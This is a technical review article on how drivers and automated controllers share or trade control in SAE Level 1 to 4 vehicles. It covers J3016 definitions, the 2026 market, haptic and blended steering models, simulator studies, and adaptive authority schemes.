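# Human-machine collaboration and shared decision-making in semi-autonomous vehicles (SAE Levels 1 to 4)

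## What each SAE level asks of the driver and of the car

A semi-autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does part of the driving and a person does the rest. The simplest keep a chosen distance from the car in front. The most capable carry passengers across a city with nobody in the driver's seat, and remote staff help when the car gets stuck. Others steer and brake for long stretches while the driver watches, and a few let the driver look away for a while before taking over again. Research on human-machine collaboration in these vehicles examines who should do which part of the driving, how the person and the computer can track each other's actions, and what happens when those actions conflict. It draws on control engineering and on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

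Engineers, regulators and carmakers usually describe the division of work between driver and car with a scale from 0 to 5. SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and vehicle industries, publishes the scale as J3016. The first edition, from January 2014, largely adopted the levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published in 2013 and added one at the top. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The SAE committee avoids the word "autonomous", reasoning that even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. "Semi-autonomous" is a common but imprecise term.

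### Four terms

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings, which means detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination or departure time is not part of the task.

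The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the maker designed a system, including road type, speed, weather, daylight, geography and sometimes clear lane markings. All of them have to hold at once. Domain and level vary independently, so the level alone is a poor guide to how capable a system is. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

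Fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave its domain. Either a person drives on, or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, or pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system may handle a motorway jam and still have no dependable way of getting the car out of traffic when one of its radars fails.

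### Levels 1 to 4

An SAE level applies to a feature while it is running, and one car can offer features at several levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. Automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it intervenes only momentarily. A Level 5 feature would drive anywhere a typical human driver could, but no carmaker sells one. Levels 1 to 4 divide the work between driver and car as follows.

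| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Stepping in when the system cannot go on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One by the car, the other by the driver | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver | Mercedes-Benz MB.Drive Assist Pro |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, after a takeover request | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car | Waymo robotaxi |

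Adaptive cruise control, which Mercedes has sold as Distronic since 1999, is a familiar Level 1 system. It keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers, watches the road and corrects the system when necessary, for instance by braking when it fails to keep the gap in a bend. Lane centring on its own is also Level 1, but with it the car steers and the driver accelerates and brakes.

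At Level 2 the car controls both its steering and its speed. A recent and ambitious example is MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Langness (2026) describes in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* after a trial in San Francisco. The driver enters a destination, and the system is meant to drive there door to door. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, gives the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The person behind the wheel remains the driver at Level 2 and must pay attention, because the system recognises and responds to only some of what happens on the road, and a human has to handle the rest.

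Level 3 removes that expectation while the system stays in its domain. With Drive Pilot running, the driver could let go of the wheel and watch a video. The driver must still be reachable, which SAE International calls being receptive and distinguishes from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a telephone ring without watching the phone. The driver must respond to a takeover request (J3016 calls it a "request to intervene") and to failures that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Regulators have their own rules for how the car must issue the request and what must happen if nobody responds.

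At Level 4, the system also performs the fallback, which Level 3 leaves to the driver, and reaches a minimal risk condition without help. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, uses Waymo's robotaxis as the standard example. Everyone aboard these cars is a passenger. A Level 4 motorway feature in a private car might still alert the person in the driver's seat as the exit approaches, but the car's safety does not depend on their response.

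At Levels 1 to 3, the system must hand over control as soon as the person requests it, but a Level 4 system may delay. For example, it may wait until the car is out of a tight curve, or until it has left a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver to manage safely.

The maker assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, so no test can establish the level. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver on board is therefore still Level 4, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the fallback.

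### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

SAE International, following a 1985 paper by the psychologist John Michon, divides driving into three tiers that operate on very different time scales. Strategic decisions concern the trip, including whether to go, when, and by which route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a speed. Operational control consists of continuous small corrections to steering, accelerator and brake, many made in a fraction of a second and without thought. The dynamic driving task includes the tactical and operational tiers, while the user makes the strategic decisions.

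In J3016, Level 1 automates part of the operational tier. Level 2 automates all of it, but the system has only a limited ability to respond to events. From Level 3 upwards, the system also handles the tactical tier.

Two Level 2 cars can now differ enormously in how much of the driving they do. According to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site 快科技, MB.Drive Assist Pro performs tactical tasks such as changing lanes, crossing junctions, making turns and responding to traffic lights. It is still a Level 2 system because the driver must watch the road and because the elements of each level are minimum capabilities.

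Driver and car can collaborate on any tier. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, uses "shared control" only when a person and a system perform one operational task through one input, such as the steering wheel. Wada's broader term, "cooperative control", covers joint work that spans several manoeuvres and may extend to tactics and route.

### Sharing, trading and supervising

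Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the terms "shared control" and "traded control" in a 1978 MIT report on remotely operated undersea machines. In their definitions, quoted in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

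*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) further divides sharing into three types. In extension, one party adds to the other's capability, as power steering adds to a driver's strength. In relief, the computer reduces the human's load, as when a lane-keeping system adds torque to the steering wheel to help hold the car near the centre of the lane. In partitioning, each does a complementary part of the task, as when the driver steers and the computer controls the speed. Trading, unlike sharing, requires someone to decide when control changes hands and who receives it. Inagaki's example is the airliner, where pilots usually fly the take-off themselves, often hand both lateral and vertical navigation to the automation in cruise, and may take one of them back for the descent. Assigning each function to one party for the whole flight would be impractical.

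Inagaki and de Winter and colleagues classify adaptive cruise control differently. For Inagaki, a driver who steers while the computer controls the speed is sharing the driving, by partitioning. De Winter and colleagues consider each control separately and call this traded control of speed, because only one party acts on speed at any moment. They would call it shared control if the accelerator pedal pushed back against the driver's foot. Their definition of sharing is stricter and more useful for cars, where steering and speed often follow different arrangements on the same trip. It also excludes lane-departure warnings and other advice, because the human alone decides and acts.

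In traded control, the human supervises during the machine's turn by delegating the task, checking the result and occasionally taking over. Under SAE International's definition, a supervising driver must monitor the feature, respond to its mistakes and do any part of the driving it leaves undone. Level 2 is therefore traded control with supervision, and Level 3 is traded control without it. Haptic lane-keeping is shared control because the driver and the controller both turn the wheel, and the SAE scale has no separate category for it.

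### What the scale leaves out

An SAE level lists the duties of the driver and the car, but does not describe how well they work together or whether the human can do what the list requires. *DEV* (2025), a proposal for automation that adapts to risk, argues that the levels do little to help drivers understand their responsibilities or to support real-time cooperation, and that at best they serve lawyers and manufacturers. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) adds the example of a routine trip that begins at Level 3 on the motorway and ends under manual control in town. J3016 defines who is in charge before and after the change, but not the coordination needed to get from one to the other. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) goes furthest, calling the levels a liability for both design and regulation.

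SAE International has a partial answer to critics of the levels. J3016 is a classification that imposes no requirements. It describes expected roles, so a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver. It works as a set of definitions, but its committee also lists clarifying the human's role and providing a framework for technical requirements among its purposes, and there the critics have a point. Engineers who start from the levels are likely to automate what they can and leave the rest to the driver. Inagaki calls this leftover allocation and faults it for ignoring human characteristics. Level 2 fits the description well, since the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is left to monitor.

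An older scale, also from Sheridan and Verplank, includes the sort of detail that the SAE levels lack. Its ten steps rank the ways a computer and a human can settle a single decision. At step 4 the computer suggests one action, at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. By step 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. Two Level 2 cars can be at different steps on this scale. One that proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to tap the indicator stalk is at step 5, and one that announces the change and goes ahead unless the driver cancels is at step 6.

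### The market in late 2026

Germany's motor transport authority approved Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and Nevada and California followed in 2023. Mercedes is now giving it up, and neither the S-Class released in January 2026 nor the revised EQS offers it. 快科技 reports that the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded at a press round table that the system had been of limited practical use. The American version worked only up to 64 km/h, in dense motorway traffic, by day, in good weather and on roads with high-definition maps. The option cost 5,000 to 9,000 euros in Germany and 2,500 dollars a year in the United States. Mercedes now plans to go straight from Level 2 to Level 4, which Burzer does not expect in series production until after 2030.

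BMW also plans to stop offering its Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), and Stellantis has shelved a Level 3 system that it had declared ready in February 2025. The report gives commercial reasons, namely a narrow operating domain, high cost and little use. Once the car takes over watching the road, its maker also takes on more legal risk and must prove that the system can handle a great many rare situations. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes the two German makers' departure from Level 3 as "for now".

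Others are still working toward Level 3. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off motorway driving from 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. In December 2025 China's industry ministry issued its first Level 3 permits, for one model from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. The permits cover specified stretches of road in Chongqing, at up to 50 km/h, and in Beijing, at up to 80 km/h. The ministry has since released a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported in August.

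Most of the money in private cars is going into Level 2. Carmakers can sell it as an option or a subscription and improve it with software updates, while the driver remains responsible. The consultancy Capgemini forecasts that the market for driver assistance will grow from 24 billion dollars in 2026 to 100 billion in the early 2030s. Carmakers are also replacing hand-written driving rules with AI models trained to turn camera images into driving actions, which helps the systems handle city streets as well as motorways. The industry calls the results "L2+" or "L2++", although J3016 does not allow fractions or qualifiers in its levels. Mercedes launched MB.Drive Assist Pro in China first, with the United States and Europe to follow; Stevens (2026), in *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, still called it "upcoming" in mid-November. The system helps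 for the whole journey but requires the driver to watch the road throughout, whereas its predecessor, Drive Pilot, let the driver stop watching in traffic jams.

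## How driver and controller steer the same wheel

Lane-keeping systems that share the steering with the driver act through a motor on the steering column. Engineers call this haptic shared control, "haptic" because it works through touch. Under the definition in *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011), the human and the automation both exert force on one control, and the position of that control remains the direct input to the vehicle. The driver can therefore still tell from the wheel how far the car is being steered, and can feel which way the controller is pulling.

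### From the road to a torque

The controller repeats a short cycle for as long as it is on. *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (Griffiths and Gillespie, 2005) describes a simple version built at the University of Michigan. The computer finds the point on the road's centreline closest to the car, then sets an aim point 10 metres further along the line. It uses the direction of the aim point to calculate the steering-wheel angle that would lead the car back to the centre. The motor then pulls the wheel towards this angle as a coiled spring would, with a torque proportional to the wheel's distance from it. The virtual spring has a stiffness of 1.2 newton metres per radian. The torque reaches its cap of 0.82 newton metres, which a driver can easily overpower, when the wheel is about 39° off target.

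A driver who feels the pull can relax their arms and let the wheel turn to the controller's angle, tense them to hold it back, or, if they agree, push along with the motor. As the car moves, its position relative to the road changes, and the cycle repeats.

Some controllers calculate torque directly, without a target steering angle. The controller in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2020) adds the car's sideways error at a point 0.3 seconds ahead to its heading error at a point 0.7 seconds ahead, using fixed weights, and multiplies the sum by a gain to get the torque. The gain acts much like stiffness in the Michigan design, so doubling it doubles the torque for the same error.

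### Two springs on one wheel

A rough way to predict where the wheel ends up is to treat the driver's arms as a second spring. Let θ_A be the controller's target angle and K_A its stiffness, and let θ_H and K_H be the same quantities for the human. When the wheel stands at an angle θ, the controller applies a torque of K_A·(θ_A − θ) and the driver one of K_H·(θ_H − θ). The wheel comes to rest where the two cancel out, at

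θ = (K_A·θ_A + K_H·θ_H) / (K_A + K_H)

The wheel settles at an average of the driver's and controller's target angles, weighted by stiffness. Suppose the driver wants 10° to get round a pothole that the controller has not detected, and the controller's target is 2°. If the driver's stiffness is 6 and the controller's is 2, the wheel settles at (2 × 2 + 6 × 10) / 8 = 8°. With the stiffnesses swapped, it settles at (6 × 2 + 2 × 10) / 8 = 4°.

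The driver pushes equally hard in both cases, with 6 × 2 = 12 units of torque at 8° and 2 × 6 = 12 units at 4°, but gets far less steering in the second. If both stiffnesses are 6, the wheel stops at 6° and the torque doubles to 24. To turn the wheel the full 10° in the first case, the driver has to push against 16 units of resistance, as if aiming for about 12.7°.

The formula leaves out the tyres, which pull the wheel back towards straight ahead and so act like a third spring with a target of 0°. It also leaves out the inertia and damping of the steering, which Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015) include in their equation of motion in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*. Human arms also don't have one fixed stiffness. In *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022)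 needed separate settings for relaxed and tense arms to make a simulated driver's arms respond like real ones. The gain that holds the joints in position was seven and a half times higher in the tense setting.

### Averaging in software

Blended control moves the averaging from the steering column into the computer. The driver's command u_H and the controller's command u_A go into a formula, and only the result reaches the wheels:

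u = α·u_H + (1 − α)·u_A

Wang, Na and colleagues (2020) review systems of this kind in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and designers can fix it or let it vary during the drive. The driver steers alone when α is 1, and the controller steers alone when it is 0. With α at 0.75, the driver's 10° and the controller's 2° give 8°, and with α at 0.25 they give 4°. The spring formula gave the same angles because it is also a blend, with α equal to K_H / (K_A + K_H).

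The two designs feel quite different to the driver, though. Under haptic shared control, the driver in the example holds a wheel that sits at 8° and pulls towards 2°. Under blended control, the wheel stays at 10° while the car steers as if it were at 8°, and the driver can't feel the correction unless the maker adds a force to signal it. Blended control also removes one way for the driver to gain influence, because gripping harder raises K_H at once but doesn't change α unless the software has a rule for it.

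The steering hardware often determines which design is possible. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) associates haptic guidance with steering that has a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, and blending with steer-by-wire, which has no such link.

Abbink and colleagues think blending conveys what the machine is doing less well than haptic guidance does. Their example is a control stick for aircraft pilots. When the pilot keeps the stick centred, the autopilot's command passes through unchanged, but the pilot feels the autopilot's actions as pushes and has to resist them to keep the stick there. A pilot who yields to a push unintentionally adds to the command. With haptic guidance, the push is towards the control position that the controller has calculated, so yielding means agreeing. They also expect blending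 to blur the operator's sense of how the vehicle handles, because the same wheel angle can steer the car by different amounts. In the pothole example, with α at 0.75, turning the wheel to 10° steers the car by 8° if the controller's command is 2°, but by 11° if it is 14°. Their argument rests on design principles, and nobody had studied the long-term effects when they made it. They also give little weight to an advantage of blending, that the driver never has to push against a motor.

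### What guidance does for steering

Griffiths and Gillespie tested their controller on eleven people, who steered with one hand along a winding simulated road at a fixed 24 km/h. Thirty obstacles stood on the centreline in each five-minute run. The controller had no information about them and kept pulling the car back to the middle, so the driver alone had to avoid them. Each person drove with and without guidance under three conditions: normally, with a blank screen that showed the road for one second at each key press, and while identifying which of three loudspeakers had played a tone.

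Away from the obstacles, guidance reduced the typical distance from the centreline by 30%, 41% and 38% in the three conditions. Drivers also asked to see the road 29% less often and located tones 18 milliseconds faster. But they hit more of the obstacles. The share hit rose from 0.57% to 2.8% in normal driving, or from about two collisions to nine among all eleven drivers, and from 1.8% to 6.4% with the blank screen. The increase in the tone condition was too small to be statistically reliable. The counts are low, but the spring model predicts more collisions when a controller's target path runs straight through an obstacle.

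A later experiment had 42 drivers of varying age and experience take curves in a fixed-base (non-moving) simulator. With the controller's guidance, their largest sideways error was 11% smaller than with manual steering, and they reversed the direction of the wheel 16% less often. The controller steering alone cut the largest error by 35%. It was more accurate than the drivers on plain curves, so the reason to keep a driver's hands on the wheel has to come from the situations that the controller gets wrong.

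*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of haptic cues for drivers busy with something else, summarises an earlier test of emergency evasive manoeuvres. When drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact, they hit the obstacle in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and in 21.2% without it.

The guidance in these experiments was always on. Critics of that approach argue that a driver should get help only after leaving acceptable limits, because people do not normally try to track the exact centre of a lane and correct only when they have strayed too far. A Delft simulator experiment compared the two approaches. Thirty-two people drove a 12-kilometre single-lane road at a fixed 100 km/h, once without guidance and once with each of four guidance systems. Two were bandwidth systems, which started to act only when they predicted that the car would be more than half a metre from the lane centre one second later.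 One stopped when the predicted error was back within half a metre, and the other kept pulling until it was down to 10 centimetres. The other two systems guided continuously, one with twice the gain of the other. Near the end of each guided drive, the experimenters switched the guidance off without warning, 41 metres before a bend.

| Condition | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Largest distance (m) | Workload (%) | Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | Largest distance after the switch-off (m) |
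|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.23 | 0.77 | 35 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Bandwidth | 0.21 | 0.60 | 33 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| Bandwidth, back to centre | 0.19 | 0.55 | 30 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Continuous | 0.16 | 0.59 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Continuous, double gain | 0.14 | 0.55 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

All four systems prevented large errors about equally well. Continuous guidance also kept the car closer to the lane centre the rest of the time, and drivers rated their workload as lower with it. The safety benefit of the extra precision is debatable, since a car 23 centimetres from the middle of a 3.6-metre lane is in no danger. Drivers were least satisfied with the simple bandwidth system, and some found its abrupt switching on and off annoying and hard to interpret.

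The most recent comparison of haptic shared control with traded control is *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). Its 24 participants drove in a virtual-reality simulator on a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h and repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic. In every automated run, the controller at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, imitating a Level 2 system that has failed to detect one. In the shared mode, driver and motor acted on the wheel together throughout. In the traded mode, the motor stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres, and began to take the steering back once the driver had stayed below that for a second.

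Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations earlier in the shared mode than in the traded mode and needed a lower peak torque. They also kept a somewhat larger time margin to the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction time probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers counted a reaction from the first opposing torques in the shared mode but from the moment control changed hands in the traded mode. Their traded mode was also deliberately basic, with no warning sounds or takeover requests. They consider the results preliminary because all the participants were young and came from one university's community.

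### When driver and controller disagree

The more the controller's path differs from the driver's, the more effort the driver needs to steer. In a double lane change through cones, Wang and colleagues found that strong guidance cut the driver's typical torque from 1.10 to 0.60 newton metres. In the Delft lane-keeping experiment, driver torque rose from 0.64 newton metres by hand to 0.85 with continuous guidance and 0.93 with the double gain. The cones made the intended path clear, so the motor did work that the driver would otherwise have done. On an open bend, a driver may prefer to hug the inside while the controller pulls towards the middle. The Delft averages also combine very different responses, since some drivers resisted the strong guidance and others almost let go of the wheel.

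A car can detect such a conflict as it happens. Nishimura and colleagues multiply the driver's torque and the controller's torque each by the car's sideways speed. A positive product means the torque is pushing the car the way it is already moving. When both products are positive, driver and controller are cooperating. When the driver's is positive and the controller's negative, the driver is leading against resistance, as when someone changes lanes while a lane-keeping system is still steering toward the old one. When the driver's is negative and the controller's positive, the system is leading, but the method cannot distinguish a driver who is yielding from one who is resisting, because that would require measuring muscle force. The researchers used the signal to weaken the guidance during a lane change and then to switch its target to the new lane.

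Mbanisi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict between driver and controller. The two may have chosen different manoeuvres, such as overtaking and staying behind, or they may be following different paths through the same manoeuvre. In simulated overtaking, shared control improved the driving and reduced the load on the driver when the two agreed. When they conflicted, the load rose and the manoeuvres became unsafe. The simulated driver was a computer model, and a real driver could behave differently by giving in or changing plan.

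Better path planning helps with the second sort. One Delft redesign predicted the line drivers would take into a curve and applied the necessary torque in advance instead of waiting for an error to build up. In a simulator, it reduced conflicts by a factor of 2.3 and the driver's torque by a factor of 3.2. Matching drivers on real roads has been harder. In a trial outside the simulator, three haptic lane-keeping systems did poorly in curves on both effectiveness and driver acceptance.

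Conflict over steering also affects what drivers believe about the vehicle. George and colleagues asked drivers after each run whether the automated vehicle had understood their intentions, and ratings were lower in runs with more opposing torque. Of their fifteen predictions linking behaviour to drivers' impressions, only this one held up. The controller was following a recorded path and took no account of the driver's intentions. A wheel that offered little opposing torque was enough to give people the impression that it did, which is useful to designers but may mislead drivers about what the system can handle.

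### Reliance and after-effects

A driver who steers for some time with a motor's help gets used to it. Researchers call the influence that remains when the help stops an after-effect, shown in the last column of the table. In the bend after the switch-off, people who had been driving with the double gain strayed up to 0.68 metres from the centre on average, against 0.46 metres for manual driving. Earlier in the drive, in an identical bend with the guidance working, they had stayed within 0.27 metres. The bandwidth systems left no measurable after-effect. The simpler one had been active for less than 3% of the time, so its users had been steering by hand almost the whole time, and most did not notice when it was switched off.

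Drivers who had been pushing against continuous guidance just before it switched off tended to swerve towards the inside of the bend, because their own force suddenly met no resistance.

The after-effects were brief, and even after the strongest guidance, drivers were on average never closer than 3.7 seconds to crossing a line in that bend. Manual drivers had come within about 2.4 seconds at some point in the six and a half minutes before the switch-off. The researchers concluded that the after-effects were less dangerous than having no continuous guidance at all. The comparison slightly favors the guidance, because it sets a single bend against a much longer drive, and manual drivers had a margin of 5.2 seconds in that bend. The guidance also failed only by switching off, and a controller that steered firmly in the wrong direction would be a harder test.

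Drivers may offset the benefit of steering guidance by driving faster, but most experiments cannot show this because they fix the car's speed. Melman, De Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, let 24 people choose their own speed along a narrow 13.9-kilometre lane marked out with cones. With continuous guidance, they drove 7 km/h faster on average than without it. Neither bandwidth guidance nor guidance that faded out between 125 and 130 km/h had this effect, though both still improved lane keeping.

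### Does guidance teach or spoil the skill?

Constant correction from the controller may prevent drivers from learning how the car responds to the wheel, in which case they will steer worse without the controller. But guidance may instead help them learn by keeping errors small while they find out what a good movement feels like. Abbink and colleagues expected that feeling the controller's actions would help drivers keep their skills, though they acknowledged that no experiment had shown this.

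Wada reports a test of the second view with reverse parking, an infrequent task that many people do badly. Eighteen drivers aged 19 to 23, who drove less than once a month, parked in a simulator ten times without guidance, then ten times with no guidance, moderate guidance or strong guidance (six drivers each), and then six more times without guidance. The motor pulled harder the farther the car was from the ideal path, so a driver who was doing well felt little pull.

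The group with strong guidance parked more accurately during the assisted trials and stayed more accurate afterwards, even when they had to choose their own starting point. The moderate group kept its gain only from the starting point it had practised, and the unguided group did not improve reliably. Drivers whose errors shrank most with guidance also tended to improve most without it. But the groups were very small, the parking space and surrounding cars never changed, and the researchers told the guided drivers to follow the wheel and not resist it. The trials after guidance came at the end of the same set of 26, so the experiment did not test whether the skill lasts.

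Guidance may work differently in parking and lane keeping. Constant guidance on a motorway can only reduce the practice of drivers who already have the skill, whereas guidance that shrinks as a learner's parking errors shrink leaves the learner more of the task. Researchers at the University of Michigan have extended the teaching idea to race driving. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes their system, which teaches advanced driving skills through the steering wheel, and an experiment with 48 people on a simulated track. Thirty-two of them had already taken part in shared-control tests, so they were more used to a motorised wheel than most people who buy a car with lane-keeping assistance.

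## How much authority the controller gets

The stiffness K_A in the spring model and the weight α in blended control determine how much authority the controller has. Guidance firm enough to keep a drowsy driver in the lane also hinders an alert driver steering around a pothole, so many designs vary the controller's authority during the drive.

### Adapting to the driver

The simplest rules calculate α from a measurement of the driver or the road. Wang and colleagues describe three shapes for these rules in their review of decision-making in shared control. Piecewise rules divide driving into safe, intermediate and dangerous states. The driver steers alone in safe states, the controller takes over in dangerous ones, and a preset blend applies in between. Exponential rules turn a yes-or-no signal, such as a drowsiness alarm, into a gradual change of α. U-shaped rules give the most help to drivers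 who are doing very little or have too much to do, and the least to those with a moderate workload.

The U shape suggests that a driver's muscle activity is hard to interpret. A tight grip may come from a driver who has a clear plan, in which case the controller should yield, or from one who is overwhelmed and needs more help. Wang and colleagues tested both interpretations in a double-lane-change experiment, using an armband to measure forearm muscle activity as a share of each driver's maximum. Under one rule, the guidance gain fell from 1 to 0 as activity rose to the maximum, and under the other it rose from 0 to 1.

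| Guidance | Driver's torque (N·m) | Error after first lane change (m) | Error after second lane change (m) | Muscle activity (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 8.1 |
| Fixed, gain 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 7.9 |
| Fixed, gain 1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 8.7 |
| Falls as grip tightens | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 7.6 |
| Rises as grip tightens | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 7.9 |

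Guidance that yielded to a tight grip beat guidance that resisted it on torque and on both errors, but it did not reliably beat strong fixed guidance on any of the three. Muscle activity stayed around 8% of the maximum in every condition, which may explain these results (see the last column). At that level, the yielding rule kept its gain near 0.92 and the resisting rule kept its gain near 0.08. The experiment therefore mostly compared strong guidance with weak guidance and provides little evidence about adaptation. The ten drivers were also all men aged 20 to 25.

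### A controller that changes its own stiffness

Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, make the choice of stiffness an optimisation problem. Every hundredth of a second the computer looks a tenth of a second ahead and adjusts the controller's stiffness and damping to minimise

J = ∫ ( w₁·‖θ_H − θ_S‖ + w₂·‖θ_A − θ_S‖ + w₃·‖τ‖ ) dt

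Here θ_H is the driver's target angle, θ_A the controller's target angle, θ_S the actual steering angle, and τ the torque that a sensor measures between the driver's hands and the motor. The first term penalises deviation from the driver's target, the second penalises deviation from the controller's target, and the third penalises conflict between the driver and the controller.

The weights determine whether the driver or the controller leads. If the driver's arms are stiff enough to steer accurately, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The controller's own target drops out of the sum, and the controller minimises what remains by softening the motor. If the driver's arms are too slack to complete the manoeuvre, the weights become 0, 0.8 and 0.2, the driver's target drops out, and the motor stiffens.

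In the hardest simulated case, the driver and controller both detect an obstacle but steer round it on opposite sides. The driver's target is 1 radian one way and the controller's is 0.9 radians the other way. With equal, fixed stiffnesses, the spring formula puts the wheel at (1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.05 radians, or about 3°. Either one alone would have avoided the obstacle, but together they steer almost straight at it. The adaptive controller resolves the conflict by adjusting the motor's stiffness to the driver's. When the driver's stiffness is 1 newton metre per radian, the motor softens and the wheel follows the driver. When it is 0.1, the motor stiffens and the wheel ends up close to the controller's target, but the driver and motor push harder against each other.

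The design's weak point is its assumption that a driver with slack arms needs overruling. It would take authority from an alert driver with relaxed hands and give it to a startled one who clenches the wheel. An earlier design from the same laboratory responds to a relaxed driver in nearly the opposite way. In Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020), *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, the controller matches its stiffness to the driver's when both steer the same way, so it softens as the driver relaxes. The only lower limit is on total torque, which must be enough for a safe manoeuvre, and the model takes that minimum as given.

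Both papers report computer simulations that leave out road forces and give the controller the driver's target and arm stiffness. For a later experiment with people, Izadi and colleagues planned to estimate stiffness from grip force and to have participants follow a set path. The set path would still give the controller the driver's target, which it would have to work out on a real road.

### Adapting to the traffic

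Authority can also depend on the danger ahead. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022) tested such a design with 13 drivers in a simulator, who had to overtake a slow truck on a two-way road as fast as they could without an accident. The controller set the motor's maximum torque based on the car's distance from the centre of its lane, how fast that distance was changing, and the distance to any oncoming vehicle. It combined these inputs by fuzzy logic, which grades each input by how well it fits labels such as "far" and "close" and then applies if-then rules to the grades. The maximum torque ranged from zero, through gentle assistance, to enough to overpower the driver.

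If the way was clear when the driver pulled out, the motor released the steering over about 0.7 seconds. If there was no time to pass, it steered the car back. The comparison system, a Level 2 lane-centring feature, switched off and did not intervene whenever the driver applied more than 3 newton metres of torque.

With variable authority, the time to collision with the oncoming vehicle stayed above 1.5 seconds in about 97% of overtaking attempts, about 20 percentage points more than with the Level 2 system. Near misses fell from seven to one. Each system had one crash, and both crashes happened on the way back into the lane, after the driver had failed to keep up enough speed to finish the manoeuvre, which the steering motor could not correct. The comparison somewhat favours variable authority because the Level 2 system had no protection against oncoming traffic. Comparing it with a fixed-authority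 controller that had the same hazard detection would have been more informative.

### Changing the driver's command as little as possible

A different approach does away with α. The driver's command u_H goes to the wheels unchanged unless it would take the car out of a safe set of states, and then the computer substitutes the nearest command that would not:

minimise ‖u − u_H‖², subject to the car staying in the safe set

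The constraint can be written as a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller lets h shrink no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value, dh/dt ≥ −γh. For example, if h is the distance to the kerb and γ is 1 per second, a car half a metre from the kerb may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second. The controller doesn't correct a driver drifting towards the kerb at 0.3 metres per second, but it slows one drifting at 0.8 to 0.5. At 10 centimetres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. The controller's authority is therefore zero for most of the drive and becomes total at the edge. The method fails if the safe set is wrong or if no available command keeps the car inside it.

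J. Christian Gerdes's group at Stanford built its safe set from two envelopes. The stability envelope limits how far the car may slide sideways and how fast it may rotate, and the other envelope is the space free of obstacles. *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, by Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, describes how Erlien, Fujita and Gerdes used the two envelopes for shared steering. At a constant speed, the computer looks for the sideways force on the front tyres that stays closest to the one the driver's steering calls for, giving less weight to later moments. *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Brown, Funke and colleagues (2016), also applied the envelopes to cars with no driver.

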